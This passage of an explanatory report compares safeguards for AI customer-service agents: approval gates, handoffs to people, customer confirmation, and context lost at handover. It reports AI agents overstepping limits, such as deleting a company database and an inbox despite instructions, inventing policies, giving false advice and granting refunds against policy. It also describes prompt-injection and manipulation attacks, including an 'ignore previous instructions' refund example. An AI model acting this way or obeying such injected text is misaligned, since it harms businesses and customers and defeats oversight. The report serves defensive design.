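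Letting a person edit the action creates a problem, because the agent made its checks before the edit. AWS gives the example of an employee with five days of leave who requests three. The agent checks the balance and finds the request acceptable. If the employee then changes the three to 100, only the application's own checks can stop the request. A refund application would also have to catch the error if a manager typed $4,800 by mistake. It must also return the actual result to the agent, or the agent may tell the customer to expect $480 when the manager agreed to $240.

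Return of control takes more work to build than user confirmation. It also applies to a whole group of actions, while developers can turn on user confirmation for individual actions. A company that wants managers to edit only refunds would therefore have to put refunds in their own group. With return of control, though, the agent never needs the ability to issue a refund.

### Where the gate is enforced

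A company can put an approval rule in the model's instructions, in the workflow around the model, or in the system that carries out the action. All three can look the same to an approver, as long as the model behaves. They come apart when it makes a mistake:

| Where the rule is | The model ignores the rule | The model enters the wrong amount | Another process issues the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
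| Model's instructions | Nothing stops the refund | The approver may see a different amount from the one paid | No protection |
| Workflow | The refund still waits | The approver can catch it, if the request and the refund use the same value | No protection |
| Payment system | The refund still waits | The approver can catch it | The refund waits, if the rule covers that process |

In *Exercise 3*, the model's instructions require the agent to confirm with the user before it changes anything. The builder then also turns on the confirmation setting, which is sensible because a model can fail to follow an instruction.

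Oracle's *Tutorial* on human approval gives an expense agent a tool for asking a manager to approve claims. The agent can approve claims under $50 by itself but needs the manager's approval for anything above that. If the model chooses when to use the tool and nothing else blocks the payment, the agent could misread a $500 claim as $50 and pay it without asking.

The refund example in Salesforce's integration guide has a similar weakness. The agent runs a flow that checks whether the customer is eligible, then uses the result to decide whether to go on to the refund. For the coffee machine, the flow would return "not eligible" because the window has closed, but that stops the refund only if the model acts on it. The company could fix this by having the refund action itself check for an eligible order or a manager's approval, and block the refund if it finds neither.

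Fin's IF/ELSE branch and Agno's pause are rules in the workflow. The model can't bypass them, because the software doesn't reach the refund until an answer arrives. But they protect only the paths where the company adds them. If the coffee-machine shop has a second Procedure that issues refunds for damaged goods, that Procedure needs its own approval step. In Fin, the question and the refund are also separate steps, so the builder has to make sure Fin pays the amount the manager approved.

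The payment company Stripe can require approval in the payment system itself, regardless of what the model understood or which Procedure it was following. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes how an administrator can require approval for refunds, for example those above a certain amount or requested by an AI agent. Stripe recognizes the agent by its API key, the password-like code a program uses to connect, which the company using Stripe has to tag as belonging to an agent. When the agent tries to issue the $480 refund, Stripe returns an `approval_required` error and creates a request for a reviewer. Stripe completes the refund only if the reviewer approves it.

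By default, Stripe requires approval for refunds by tagged agents, although a company using Stripe can change or delete the rule. Nobody can approve their own request, but Stripe treats an agent as separate from the account's administrator, so even the owner of a one-person shop can approve a refund the agent requests.

A company can still leave gaps. The default rules don't apply if a developer connects the agent with an untagged key. They cover refunds but not credits to a customer's balance, so the company has to add a rule for those. Otherwise, an agent with access to both could give the coffee-machine customer $480 in credit without anyone's approval.

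A rule based only on the amount can also miss a large refund split into smaller ones. If the threshold is $100, an agent could pay the $480 in five refunds of $96, perhaps only because an earlier attempt at the full amount didn't go through. Stripe lets administrators add a condition on the number of requests within a period. Only one active rule can apply to an action, so the shop would use a single rule that covers refunds of more than $100 and also applies when there are more than a certain number of refunds in a day.

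A model might mistake the `approval_required` error for an ordinary failure and apologize to the customer or try again. The developer should have it tell the customer that the refund is waiting for approval. Stripe reports approval and success as separate events because an approved refund can still fail, so the agent should wait for the success event before telling the customer that the money is on its way.

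## Which risks does each safeguard address?

Stripe's approval rule can stop an AI agent from paying out $480, but it does nothing for a customer who has received bad advice or badly needs to talk to someone. A handoff can help those customers, provided that something triggers it. Customer confirmation mostly prevents misunderstandings. Between them, the three safeguards still leave some gaps:

| Failure | Conversation handoff | Employee approval | Customer confirmation |
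|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a wrong or unauthorized action | Only if something triggers a transfer before the action runs | Yes, if that type of action needs approval and the approver spots the error | Catches a misunderstanding, but not a refund the customer wants and shouldn't get |
| Malicious text leads the agent to propose an action | Unlikely, because the agent doesn't know that the text has misled it | Yes, on the same conditions | Only if someone other than the customer wrote the text |
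| The agent gives false advice | Only if something triggers a transfer and the representative corrects the advice | No, unless an employee also reviews messages | No, because the customer believes the advice |
| The agent can't solve the problem | Yes, if the agent or the software recognizes the failure, or the customer asks | No, because there is nothing to approve | No |
| The customer is distressed | Yes, if the agent, the customer or a supervisor raises it | No, because the approver judges the action | No |
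| The agent refuses to connect the customer to a person | Only if a rule, a button or a supervisor can start the transfer | No | No |
| The agent never proposes an action the customer needs | Only if the customer objects or a rule covers the case | No, because no request reaches the approver | No |

The approval column applies only when the software enforces the approval and the approver reads the request rather than clicking "yes" out of habit.

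### When the agent is confident and wrong

Developers attach an approval requirement to a type of action, such as canceling an order in OpenAI's example, so it applies however confident the model is. If the agent confuses two orders and tries to cancel the wrong one with high confidence, a person still gets a request to approve the cancellation.

Many handoffs, by contrast, depend on the agent to detect a problem. Twilio, which sells software for handling calls and messages, has developers give the language model a handoff tool and written guidance, and the model decides when to use the tool.

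An agent often fails to notice a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake. Suppose a coffee-machine shop has a 30-day refund window, which its agent has misread as 60 days. A refund on day 42 then looks routine, so the agent has no reason to ask for help. An approval rule for refunds would send the request to the finance manager anyway.

AWS advises against letting a language model decide which actions need approval if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because that text could cause it to mark a request as low-risk. AWS instead recommends fixed rules based on the kind of action and signals such as how often requests arrive. A model can help assess the risk, but the rules have to check its assessment.

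Handoffs don't have to depend on the agent either, though. Rules, customers and supervisors can all start one.

A company can set a rule in Intercom that hands over every conversation in which the order total exceeds a certain value. When the rule applies, Fin doesn't generate an answer. A limit of $400 would send the coffee-machine customer to a representative regardless of Fin's confidence about the refund.

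Some rules still rely on the model, however. Fin describes its escalation rules as deterministic, meaning the same data always produces the same result. But that data can include "Sentiment", an attribute Fin detects during the conversation. If Fin classifies a polite complaint as neutral, a rule for negative sentiment won't apply. A rule based on the order total is safer, as long as the total comes from the shop's own records.

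Customers know when they are unhappy, but they often can't tell whether the agent is right. A supervisor reading along may notice a mistake the customer misses, but not always in time. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a round-up from a British accountancy body, describes how a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, in nine seconds. The company's founder was monitoring the agent at the time but could not stop it.

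So a company can set up a handoff to be as independent of the agent as an approval. An approval can also depend on the agent. With "Ask for input", Fin requests a teammate's input on its draft only when its confidence is below a threshold, so a wrong draft with confidence above the threshold goes straight to the customer. At the highest setting, Fin always requests input.

Even so, approvals are usually easier to make independent than handoffs. A company knows which actions it has given its agent and can decide in advance which of them need approval. It can't make a similar list of everything that might go wrong in a conversation.

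A company can lose this advantage by trying to save its approvers time. AWS describes "persistent trust grants", in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and the agent then carries out matching actions without asking. If the finance manager approved all future refunds for coffee machines, the agent could misread the refund window every day without her hearing about it. AWS recommends limiting each grant to something specific, and either disallowing grants for riskier actions or having the reviewer reconfirm them at set intervals.

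Approvals also miss mistakes in which the agent never calls the tool, because only a tool call triggers a request. Suppose the shop has extended its refund window for the holidays and the agent doesn't know. The agent tells the customer it is too late for a refund. The finance manager gets no request, and the customer doesn't ask for a person because they believe the answer is final.

One solution is to treat refusals as actions too. The workflow would require the agent to end every refund conversation with either "issue refund" or "decline refund", and a manager would approve some or all of the refusals. The workflow has to enforce this choice because an agent that can overlook a refund the customer is owed can also fail to record that it declined one.

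### Customers who need a person

Approving an agent's actions does not help when the customer needs to talk to someone else. The agent may have no action to propose, and the approver may never see how the customer feels.

A problem the agent can't solve is the easiest of these failures to catch, because software can count failed attempts, as OpenAI recommends. Fin offers a handoff when a customer repeats themselves across three turns, but this doesn't help customers who give up after two.

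Distress is harder to detect. By default, Fin can hand a conversation to a human when it detects strong frustration or anger, although it may first try to solve the problem itself. But a vulnerable customer may not sound angry. A recently bereaved customer could write a short, polite message that looks like any other request to close an account. Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it* suggests writing specific guidance for vulnerable customers. That seems sensible, but Fin still has to recognize these customers from what they write.

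Fin's documentation also warns against making such guidance too broad. Most customers accept a handoff when the agent offers one, even if the agent could have solved the problem, so vague guidance causes many unnecessary transfers. Intercom's help page advises against instructions like "escalate if the customer is upset" unless a handoff is always the right outcome. However, its sample guidance tells Fin to escalate immediately if a customer expresses irritation or disappointment.

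The company behind Fin has a financial interest in this advice. It charges for conversations that Fin resolves, but when a teammate takes over after an "Ask for input" request, it doesn't bill the conversation as a resolution. A company that uses Fin should decide for itself how to weigh unnecessary handoffs against missed ones. An unnecessary handoff wastes a few minutes of a representative's time, while a missed one could leave a person in distress talking to software.

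A company can also use the handoff settings to keep customers from reaching its staff. According to Fin's article, rules and guidance can prevent a handoff as easily as trigger one. Intercom adds that when a customer clearly asks for a human, Fin may not always follow guidance against escalating. But Fin won't offer a human if the company hasn't set up anywhere to send the conversation.

The agent may then be what is blocking the customer's request, so the remedy can't depend on the agent. A company can add a chat button that lets customers choose a person, or have supervisors transfer conversations themselves. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January businesses in California must try to reach a person within 15 minutes or call the customer back.

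### What customer confirmation can't do

Customer confirmation works well against misunderstandings, because the customer knows what they want better than anyone at the company does. If a customer wants to return one of two coffee machines they bought and the agent picks the wrong order, the customer can say no when the agent asks them to confirm.

Confirmation can also protect the customer from malicious text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party misleading a model by putting malicious instructions into the conversation. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* explains how such instructions can reach an agent through the information it looks up. The agent may follow them, so AWS recommends asking the user before running certain actions. For example, a planted instruction might lead the agent to try to change the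 delivery address for a customer's order. When asked to confirm, the customer would see a change they hadn't requested and could refuse it.

But asking the customer to confirm an action doesn't protect the company when the customer is the one misleading the agent. In a sample attack from OpenAI's guide to building agents, a user tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000, and that user would also confirm the refund if asked.

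A dishonest customer can also be more subtle. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a human representative who can give out refunds and gift cards. A customer might falsely claim that an earlier refund never arrived, or threaten harm if the representative doesn't pay. According to OpenAI, the most effective attacks on AI agents increasingly resemble this kind of manipulation. Software that screens incoming text usually misses the more developed attacks, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie. In testing, a 2025 attack that sent a ChatGPT user an email resembling routine office business worked half the time.

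OpenAI therefore recommends assuming that some attempts will succeed and limiting what the agent can do in those cases. A shop could cap the total refunds each customer can get from the agent and send anything above the cap to an employee. The employee is more likely than the agent to resist the customer because she isn't under pressure in the conversation. She could still approve a bad refund if the agent's request repeats the customer's false claim as fact.

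Customer confirmation also needs software to enforce it. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. According to ICAEW, the inbox was so large that the agent lost her original instruction. A confirmation setting like AWS's doesn't depend on the model's memory.

### Two cases of false advice

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay.

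In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer (Rivers, 2024). The airline had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

An approval step wouldn't have prevented this. The chatbot gave an answer and proposed no action, so an employee would have had nothing to approve. Customer confirmation wouldn't have helped either, since Moffatt had no reason to doubt the answer.

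Talking to a person didn't help. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and a representative said that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Rivers found no evidence that the representative told Moffatt whether it was possible to apply after traveling. This call wasn't a handoff from the chatbot, and the representative may well not have known what the chatbot had written. But a handoff without the transcript could easily go the same way, because a representative has to know what the false advice was to correct it.

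Air Canada's staff later had to decide on a single action, the partial refund. In February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay. An approver can make the same mistake. In the coffee-machine case, the agent has already hinted that an exception is likely. A finance manager who refuses the $480 because the window has closed is applying the policy correctly, but she should consider that hint before she answers.

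Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports another case, from the company that makes the coding assistant Cursor. In April 2025, Cursor users found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. Those who contacted support got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described one device per subscription as a "core security feature". Sam was a bot, and the policy didn't exist. Some users reportedly canceled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, apologized on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

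Here too, the bot only sent an email. An employee reviewing its replies before they went out would probably have caught this one, since she would not have heard of any such policy. But a review triggered by low confidence might have missed it, because the answer contained no sign of doubt.

A handoff was also unlikely. The users had asked a simple question, so a rule about large orders or important customers would not necessarily have applied. A rule for unexplained logouts would have worked, but only if the company had expected the problem. Customers who believed that Sam was human had no reason to ask for a person. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticized Cursor for not telling users that Sam was a bot. If the emails had made this clear, more users might have questioned the answer or asked for a representative.

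### A support tool that helped the wrong people

Harmful actions can be harder to notice than false advice, because the person in the conversation may be getting what they want. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask for a password-reset link by email, but the system didn't properly check that the email address belonged to the account, so attackers could receive links for other people's accounts. According to SecurityWeek, many did this simply by asking the chatbot to link their own address to the account they wanted.

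The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May, more than six weeks later. The total may be somewhat too high. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls the state's figure of 37 an upper bound because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets.

Meta blames a bug in separate code and says the tool worked as intended. If so, there was no reason for the tool to hand any of these conversations to a human. The attackers wouldn't have asked for a person, and the account owners, who would have objected, weren't in the chat. Customer confirmation wouldn't have helped, because the tool would have asked the attacker to confirm.

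Requiring an employee's approval could have stopped the resets, but only if the approval request showed that the email address was new to the account. If the software had filled in that request using the same faulty check, the approver might have seen nothing wrong. Instagram also probably gets too many reset requests for employees to read them all.

Meta promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool. Fixing the check is better than requiring approval, because software can reject a mismatched address every time. Approval makes more sense for exceptions, such as an owner who has lost access to their old email account and has to prove their identity another way.

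Evidence about agents that issue bad refunds is thinner. Amla (2026), an executive at the consultancy Kyndryl, describes an agent that a customer talked into a refund against company policy. The customer then left a glowing public review, and the agent began to grant refunds more freely. Digital Today reports a similar story from Suja Viswesan of IBM, about an agent that ignored the refund policy. Both are anecdotes about unnamed companies, and a review could change an agent's behavior only if the company fed reviews back to it. But if Amla's account is accurate, requiring approval for refunds outside the policy could have stopped the first refund, before the agent had a review to learn from.

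### What each safeguard is worth

Suppose the coffee-machine shop's agent prepares 1,000 refunds of $480 each, and 3% of them are wrong. Without any check, the shop loses $14,400 on 30 bad refunds.

The shop could have the finance manager approve every refund. Each approval costs $2 of her time, and she catches 80% of the errors. Or it could hand over 10% of the conversations to representatives, at $9 each. Suppose that these conversations contain a third of the errors, and that the representatives correct them all. The net savings are:

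```
Approval = N × (p × c × L − a)
         = 1,000 × (0.03 × 0.8 × $480 − $2)
         = $9,520

Handoff  = N × (p × s × L − h × b)
         = 1,000 × (0.03 × 1/3 × $480 − 0.1 × $9)
         = $3,900
```

N is the number of refunds, p is the share that are wrong, and L is the loss on each wrong refund. For approval, c is the share of errors the manager catches and a is the cost of each approval. For handoff, s is the share of all errors that occur in transferred conversations, h is the share of conversations transferred, and b is the cost of each transfer.

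The approvals cost $2,000 and stop 24 bad refunds, worth $11,520. The handoffs cost $900 and correct 10 errors, worth $4,800. This assumes that the shop is fairly good at choosing which conversations to transfer. If it chose at random, the transferred conversations would contain about three errors, and the net saving from handoffs would be $540.

Approval does better here mainly because it covers every refund. If the manager looked at only the 100 refunds that would otherwise go to representatives, she would catch eight of the 10 errors and save $3,640 after costs, slightly less than the $3,900 from handing them over. The other 900 refunds contain 20 errors, and nothing in the agent's conversations suggested a need to check them.

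The result depends on the assumptions. Handoff would be the better choice if the transferred conversations contained at least 22 of the 30 errors, or if the manager got careless and caught fewer than about 41% of the errors. If the manager caught fewer than about 14%, approval would cost more than it saved. The formulas leave out the cost of making customers wait and of refunds the manager wrongly refuses.

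Now suppose that the failure is bad advice instead. In 1,000 other conversations, the agent only answers questions, and in 3% of them it tells the customer something false that later costs the shop $480. The agent proposes no actions, so the manager gets no requests. She catches no errors and spends no time, which makes both c and a zero:

```
Approval = 1,000 × (0.03 × 0 × $480 − $0) = $0
```

Handoff would still save $3,900 on the same assumptions, but those assumptions are less realistic for advice. The representatives would have to find out what the agent had told each customer and correct it before the customer relied on it, which didn't happen when Moffatt phoned Air Canada.

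The shop could instead have an employee review the agent's messages before they go out. If she also catches 80% of the errors, she saves the shop $11,520. At $2 per message, that pays for 5,760 reviews, or just under six for each conversation. If conversations are longer than that, the shop would lose money by reviewing every message. It would do better to review only messages about subjects where a false answer is expensive, such as its refund rules.

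## What context is lost when a conversation is handed over?

After a handoff, the representative depends on the context package to learn what has happened, because the AI agent has left the conversation and the customer may not want to start again.

An agent works with more than the words in the chat. In the coffee-machine case, the representative would need eight layers of context:

| Layer | In the coffee-machine case | How it gets lost |
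|---|---|---|
| Words said | The customer's request and the agent's replies | A summary drops a detail, or no transcript arrives |
| Verified identity | The agent has checked who the customer is | The result stays in the agent's session |
| Data retrieved | The order, the price and the purchase date | The agent looked them up but never repeated them in the chat |
| Actions done or half done | A $480 refund is ready but hasn't run | The transcript shows messages, not tool calls |
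| Promises made | The agent hinted that an exception is likely | The summary covers the customer's problem and skips the agent's replies |
| Policy limits | The window closed 12 days ago, and the agent can't waive it | The limit turns into a passing remark |
| Reason for the transfer | Someone has to decide on the exception | The representative sees only that a chat has arrived |
| Customer's mood | Hopeful, because of the hint | A label such as "neutral" replaces it |

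Some of these losses are minor. The order is still in the shop's system, so the representative can look it up again in a few seconds. If the identity check is lost, the customer has to answer another round of questions. Even if the summary says "customer verified", the representative may be right to repeat the questions when the package doesn't show how the agent did the check, because the summary might reflect only the customer's own claim.

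The half-finished refund is riskier. If the summary reads "processed a $480 refund", she will tell the customer the money is on its way, and nobody will send it. If the summary leaves out a refund that did go through, she may issue it again.

The most harmful omission here is the assistant's hint that an exception was likely, which appears only in the transcript, perhaps as half a sentence in a message about something else. Suppose the summary reads, "Customer wants a refund for a $480 coffee machine. The refund window closed 12 days ago." Both sentences are true, and a representative who reads them would naturally refuse. When the customer then repeats what the assistant said, the representative has to search the transcript while the customer waits or doubt the customer's word.

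A summary can also mention the exception but omit the agent's promise. "The customer is hoping for an exception" is accurate, but it leaves out that the agent raised the hope. "Exception likely" may lead the person taking over to think that someone with authority has already agreed. She needs to know both that the agent said an exception was likely and that nobody has approved it.

The customer's mood won't warn her either. At the moment of transfer the customer is probably cheerful, because they expect a yes.

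### What each product passes on

Vendors document the transfer of the words better than the transfer of anything else.

A representative who takes over a phone call from Agentforce sees the full transcript, a summary and any case the agent created, according to Salesforce's *From Chat to Calls*. In a web chat, Makana's flow sends the conversation history with the session. A case could hold most of the other layers of context if the company adds fields for them and the agent fills them in. This takes some planning because Agentforce's default handoff skips the instructions that would make the agent collect information first.

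Copilot Studio sends the full conversation history and a list of variables. Microsoft's standard variables include the customer's language, the phrases that triggered each topic, the last topic and an optional private message to the representative. Copilot Studio also sends every variable the builder defined, so a builder could create one for verified identity and another for the amount of a pending refund.

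Two details in Microsoft's list could mislead a representative. The list of topics includes those the customer triggered but not those the agent was redirected to. If a customer triggers "Return item", which then redirects to "Refund exceptions", the representative sees only "Return item". Copilot Studio also merges the variables from all topics before the transfer and, where names are similar, keeps only the most recent one. If the refund topic and a later delivery topic both store an "Amount", a $15 delivery fee could replace the $480 refund. Giving the variables distinct names would prevent this.

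Programmers who build agents on Azure decide what goes into the escalation summary. Microsoft shows the representative this summary only after she accepts the chat, so she can't use it to judge whether she is the right person to handle a refund exception. The routing rules have to determine that from the labeled values alone.

Fin's default depends on how the handoff starts. When code requests the handoff on Intercom's own helpdesk, Fin summarizes the conversation and opens a new one for the teammate, with the summary as an internal note. The programmer can add up to 10,000 characters of background, which Intercom places above the summary. Intercom intends this for companies where another agent directs Fin and has information that Fin lacks. The background would be a good place for the identity check and the prepared refund.

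In an ordinary Fin workflow, the company has to add the summary as a step. According to Intercom's *AI Issue Summary vs. AI Conversation Summary*, the company needs the Expert plan, the conversation must have at least four messages, and Intercom posts no more than two summaries per conversation and 1,500 per company in an hour. The four-message minimum does little harm because three messages are quick to read. The hourly cap matters more because a large company would reach it during an outage, when its representatives are busiest. They can still press a button to summarize a conversation.

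Other vendors include different information. Ada, which sells customer-service agents, says in *Transcript summaries* that its summaries cover text messages but not button clicks. If the customer clicked "Yes" to accept a refund to the original card, the summary would omit that agreement. Cisco's summaries of phone calls include the reason for the transfer. Applied Labs' *Conversation Handling* describes a card that appears in the chat when the agent escalates, with the reason, the agent's actions so far, the customer's detected sentiment, and suggested next steps.

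The Applied Labs card comes closest to covering the eight layers, but neither it nor Microsoft's standard variables have an entry for what the agent has led the customer to expect. A company that wants its representatives to know what the agent promised has to arrange that itself.

### Phone calls and other vendors' systems

Handing over a phone call loses more context. A transcript exists only if someone has turned on transcription, which Microsoft says is the administrator's job in Dynamics 365. Even then, a transcript of "fine, I suppose" doesn't show whether the caller sounded relieved or furious.

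More context is lost when the call moves to another company's phone system. According to Microsoft's *Configure SIP X-headers for voice-enabled agents*, a Microsoft voice agent that transfers a call to an outside number can attach five extra fields of up to 256 characters each, or roughly 200 words in total. (SIP is a standard for setting up calls over the internet.) Before this feature, planned for September 2025, Microsoft offered only one field of 128 characters.

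Two hundred words are enough for the coffee machine, if the company chooses them well:

```
X-Customer: verified by emailed code at 14:02
X-Order:    coffee machine, $480, refund window closed 12 days ago
X-Pending:  $480 refund prepared, NOT issued
X-Promise:  agent said an exception is likely, nobody has approved it
X-Reason:   someone must decide on the exception
```

The receiving phone system must be able to read and display these fields. If both systems can open the same case, it may be simpler to send just the case number and keep the details in the case.

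Fin Voice, the version of Fin that answers phones, stores a recording, a transcript and an AI summary of each call in Fin. If the company uses an outside phone provider, Fin passes the caller to a person by forwarding the call to a number. Intercom's *Deploy Fin Voice* advises setting up a dedicated number or queue for these calls, but doesn't mention any data being sent with them. A representative who doesn't also have Fin's inbox open might start with no information except what the caller says.

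Text conversations keep more of their context when they move between vendors, but not automatically. For a contact center that Copilot Studio doesn't support directly, a company has to write its own connecting program, or adapter, as Microsoft's *Configure handoff to any generic engagement hub* describes. Copilot Studio sends the transcript as an attachment and the variables separately, so an adapter that reads only the attachment would deliver the full chat without the variable that holds the identity check result.

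The 10,000 characters of background that a programmer can add in Intercom don't appear when the company uses the standalone version of Fin. Intercom's help pages also differ about the summary note. *Get AI conversation summaries* describes the note as visible after a handover to an outside helpdesk, such as Zendesk. The page that lists the hourly limits adds the condition that the connection must be set to copy internal notes. It would be sensible to hand over a test conversation and check what arrives.

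### "No need for customers to repeat themselves"

Salesforce's *AI Agents Are Smart — Knowing When To Step Aside Makes Them Smarter* promises "No repeated questions, no lost details" when Agentforce hands a conversation to a representative. It says the representative can open the same support console the agent used and see everything the customer has already shared. The article on phone calls similarly concludes that nobody needs to ask the customer for a recap.

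By that reasoning, representatives will use the context because they have access to it. A representative with the console in front of her can find the hint about an exception, but whether she does depends on how much time she has and whether she knows to look. Salesforce gives no figures on how often Agentforce customers have to repeat themselves.

Most independent figures predate AI agents. *Stop Trying to Delight Your Customers* (Dixon, Freeman and Toman, *Harvard Business Review*, 2010) reported that 56% of customers had to explain an issue again. This gives a baseline for Salesforce's claim, from a time when employees passed customers to each other, but it doesn't show whether a transcript and a summary fix the problem.

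A company could measure this loss by reviewing a sample of its own handoffs and counting how often the representative asked for something the customer had already given the agent. The reviewer should leave out deliberate repeats, such as a second identity check. The reviewer should also count the agent's promises that the representative contradicted, since customers don't always object.

### When a restriction becomes a suggestion

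Two experiments from 2026 tested what gets through a handoff, though in both of them the receiver was another language model.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies restrictions in handoffs between AI models. In one of its invented office tasks, a vendor summary is due before a deadline, but the security team hasn't approved it. A first model with access to all the records identifies the missing approval. A second step produces the handoff, and a third model, which can't see the policy itself, reads the handoff and picks an action from a list. The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model setups, and the first model correctly identified the problem in every run.

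The researchers measured two things. They counted a restriction as *deactivated* if the handoff omitted it, lost a necessary part of it or reduced it to a caveat. They also counted how often the third model chose the forbidden action, such as sending the summary anyway. Some of their results were:

| What happened to the restriction in the handoff | Deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
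| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, with its structure kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Set beside a similar past case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for the receiver to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In many of the failures, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval. One described it as a formality that someone would complete afterwards, and the third model then sent the summary. In a refund case, "A manager must approve this refund" could become "slightly outside the window, may want to check with a manager".

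A damaged handoff doesn't always lead to visible harm. In a separate comparison with 48 runs per version, a light summary deactivated a quarter of the restrictions, but the third model never chose a forbidden action. The version labeled a normal handoff deactivated all the restrictions, and the model chose the forbidden action in 54.2% of runs. A company that only checks for bad refunds could therefore fail to notice when handoffs first start deactivating restrictions.

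Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 of the handoffs, running each one twice. Without repairs, the third model chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they added back four facts: that the action was blocked, what had to happen first, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime. Leaving out any one of the last three did not change the model's action. Leaving out the fact that the action was blocked raised the rate to 7.0%, and the model recognized the restriction in only 40.6% of runs.

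Telling the third model to check for authorization also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, even though the handoffs were as bad as before. This check resembles Stripe's approval rule, which would hold the $480 refund regardless of what the representative had read. But the rule applies only when she tries to issue the refund, and by then she may already have told the customer that it is coming.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real company. The researchers designed the conditions to put pressure on the restriction, and instructed the third model to trust the handoff and not to treat caveats as a reason to stop. A human representative has usually learned the refund policy and can ask a colleague. The tasks covered only prohibitions, so extending the result to promises is a guess. It seems a fair one, since "we will probably make an exception" can soften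 into "the customer would like an exception" in the same way.

### Transcript, summary or structured record

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of context package. One part of the test has 739 invented tasks in which a model takes over unfinished work. The tasks include partly handled customer orders, half-finished coding jobs, and cases where the user's earlier choices still hold but other facts have changed.

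Six models each took over from the same histories with three different packages: the full history, the most recent part of the transcript, and a *structured state*, which is a record GPT-4.1 wrote of the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. GPT-5.4 was also given a prose summary by GPT-4.1 and, as a reference point, the expected facts themselves. The recent transcript and the summary were no longer than the structured state.

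The researchers checked each result against a list of between 8 and 17 yes-or-no requirements. The average score is the share of requirements met, and a task counts as complete only if the model met all of them. GPT-5.4 did as follows:

| Package | Average score | Tasks complete |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3 | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 89.7 | 44.7% |
| Structured record | 92.8 | 52.1% |
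| Full history | 94.5 | 57.9% |
| Expected facts supplied | 98.3 | 85.3% |

The prose summary, which most customer-service products offer, did worst, slightly worse than even the unedited last part of the conversation. Some summaries were cut short to fit the length limit, but the structured record still led by 3.04 points on 429 tasks where the summary wasn't cut short and both writers had the same information.

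The structured record's lead over the recent transcript is less secure. Compared with the transcript, the structured record raised the share of completed tasks by 7 to 12 percentage points for all six models. When Li and colleagues also required the model to report the order's status correctly, five of the six completed fewer tasks with the structured record than with the transcript. Chance could explain most of those five differences, but a shop that cares about order status should still test its own record before trusting the general result. The full history doesn't have this weakness in the main results, where it beat both shorter packages for every model.

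Having the right information didn't always prevent mistakes. In one task, the first agent had already updated the address on an order, and the structured record included that update, but Qwen 3.5 Plus updated the address again and never sent the final report. Across 19 tasks in which both short packages recorded a finished update, models repeated it in two of 114 runs with the structured record and in none with the transcript. Two cases are too few to show that the transcript works better, but a repeated refund would cost $480. The repeat-safe refund command that protects an approval after a long wait is just as useful after a handoff.

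### How far this applies to people

The two experiments' evidence about writing a handoff applies to human receivers much better than their evidence about reading one. If a model's summary leaves out the hint about the exception, the hint is missing whether a model or a representative reads it. The softening that Sun and colleagues measured also happens before the receiver is involved.

A language model can read a full history within seconds, but a human representative with four chats open may skip parts of it because other customers are waiting. The full history is therefore probably less of an advantage for her. However, she can ask the customer questions, which none of the receiving models could do.

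Hospitals offer better evidence about people, because a patient's doctor changes with every shift. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a method called I-PASS at nine hospitals. The name stands for what a handoff should cover:

- illness severity
- patient summary
- action list
- situation awareness and contingency planning, meaning what might go wrong and what to do then
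- synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back and asks questions

The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. The spoken handoff took barely longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also trained their doctors and observed their handoffs, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single element of I-PASS. But the method shows that people can pass on more of the important information without talking for longer.

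Most of I-PASS translates easily. The action list would include the prepared refund, and the contingency plan would cover what to tell the customer if the refund is denied. Customer-service products lack the last step. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) found that the documentation for Copilot Studio, Fin and Agentforce shows that context reaches the representative, but not that the representative has understood it. They propose that the receiving team explain what it has taken over and name any open questions before anyone relies on the handover. They also warn that someone can repeat the main points correctly without understanding the rest.

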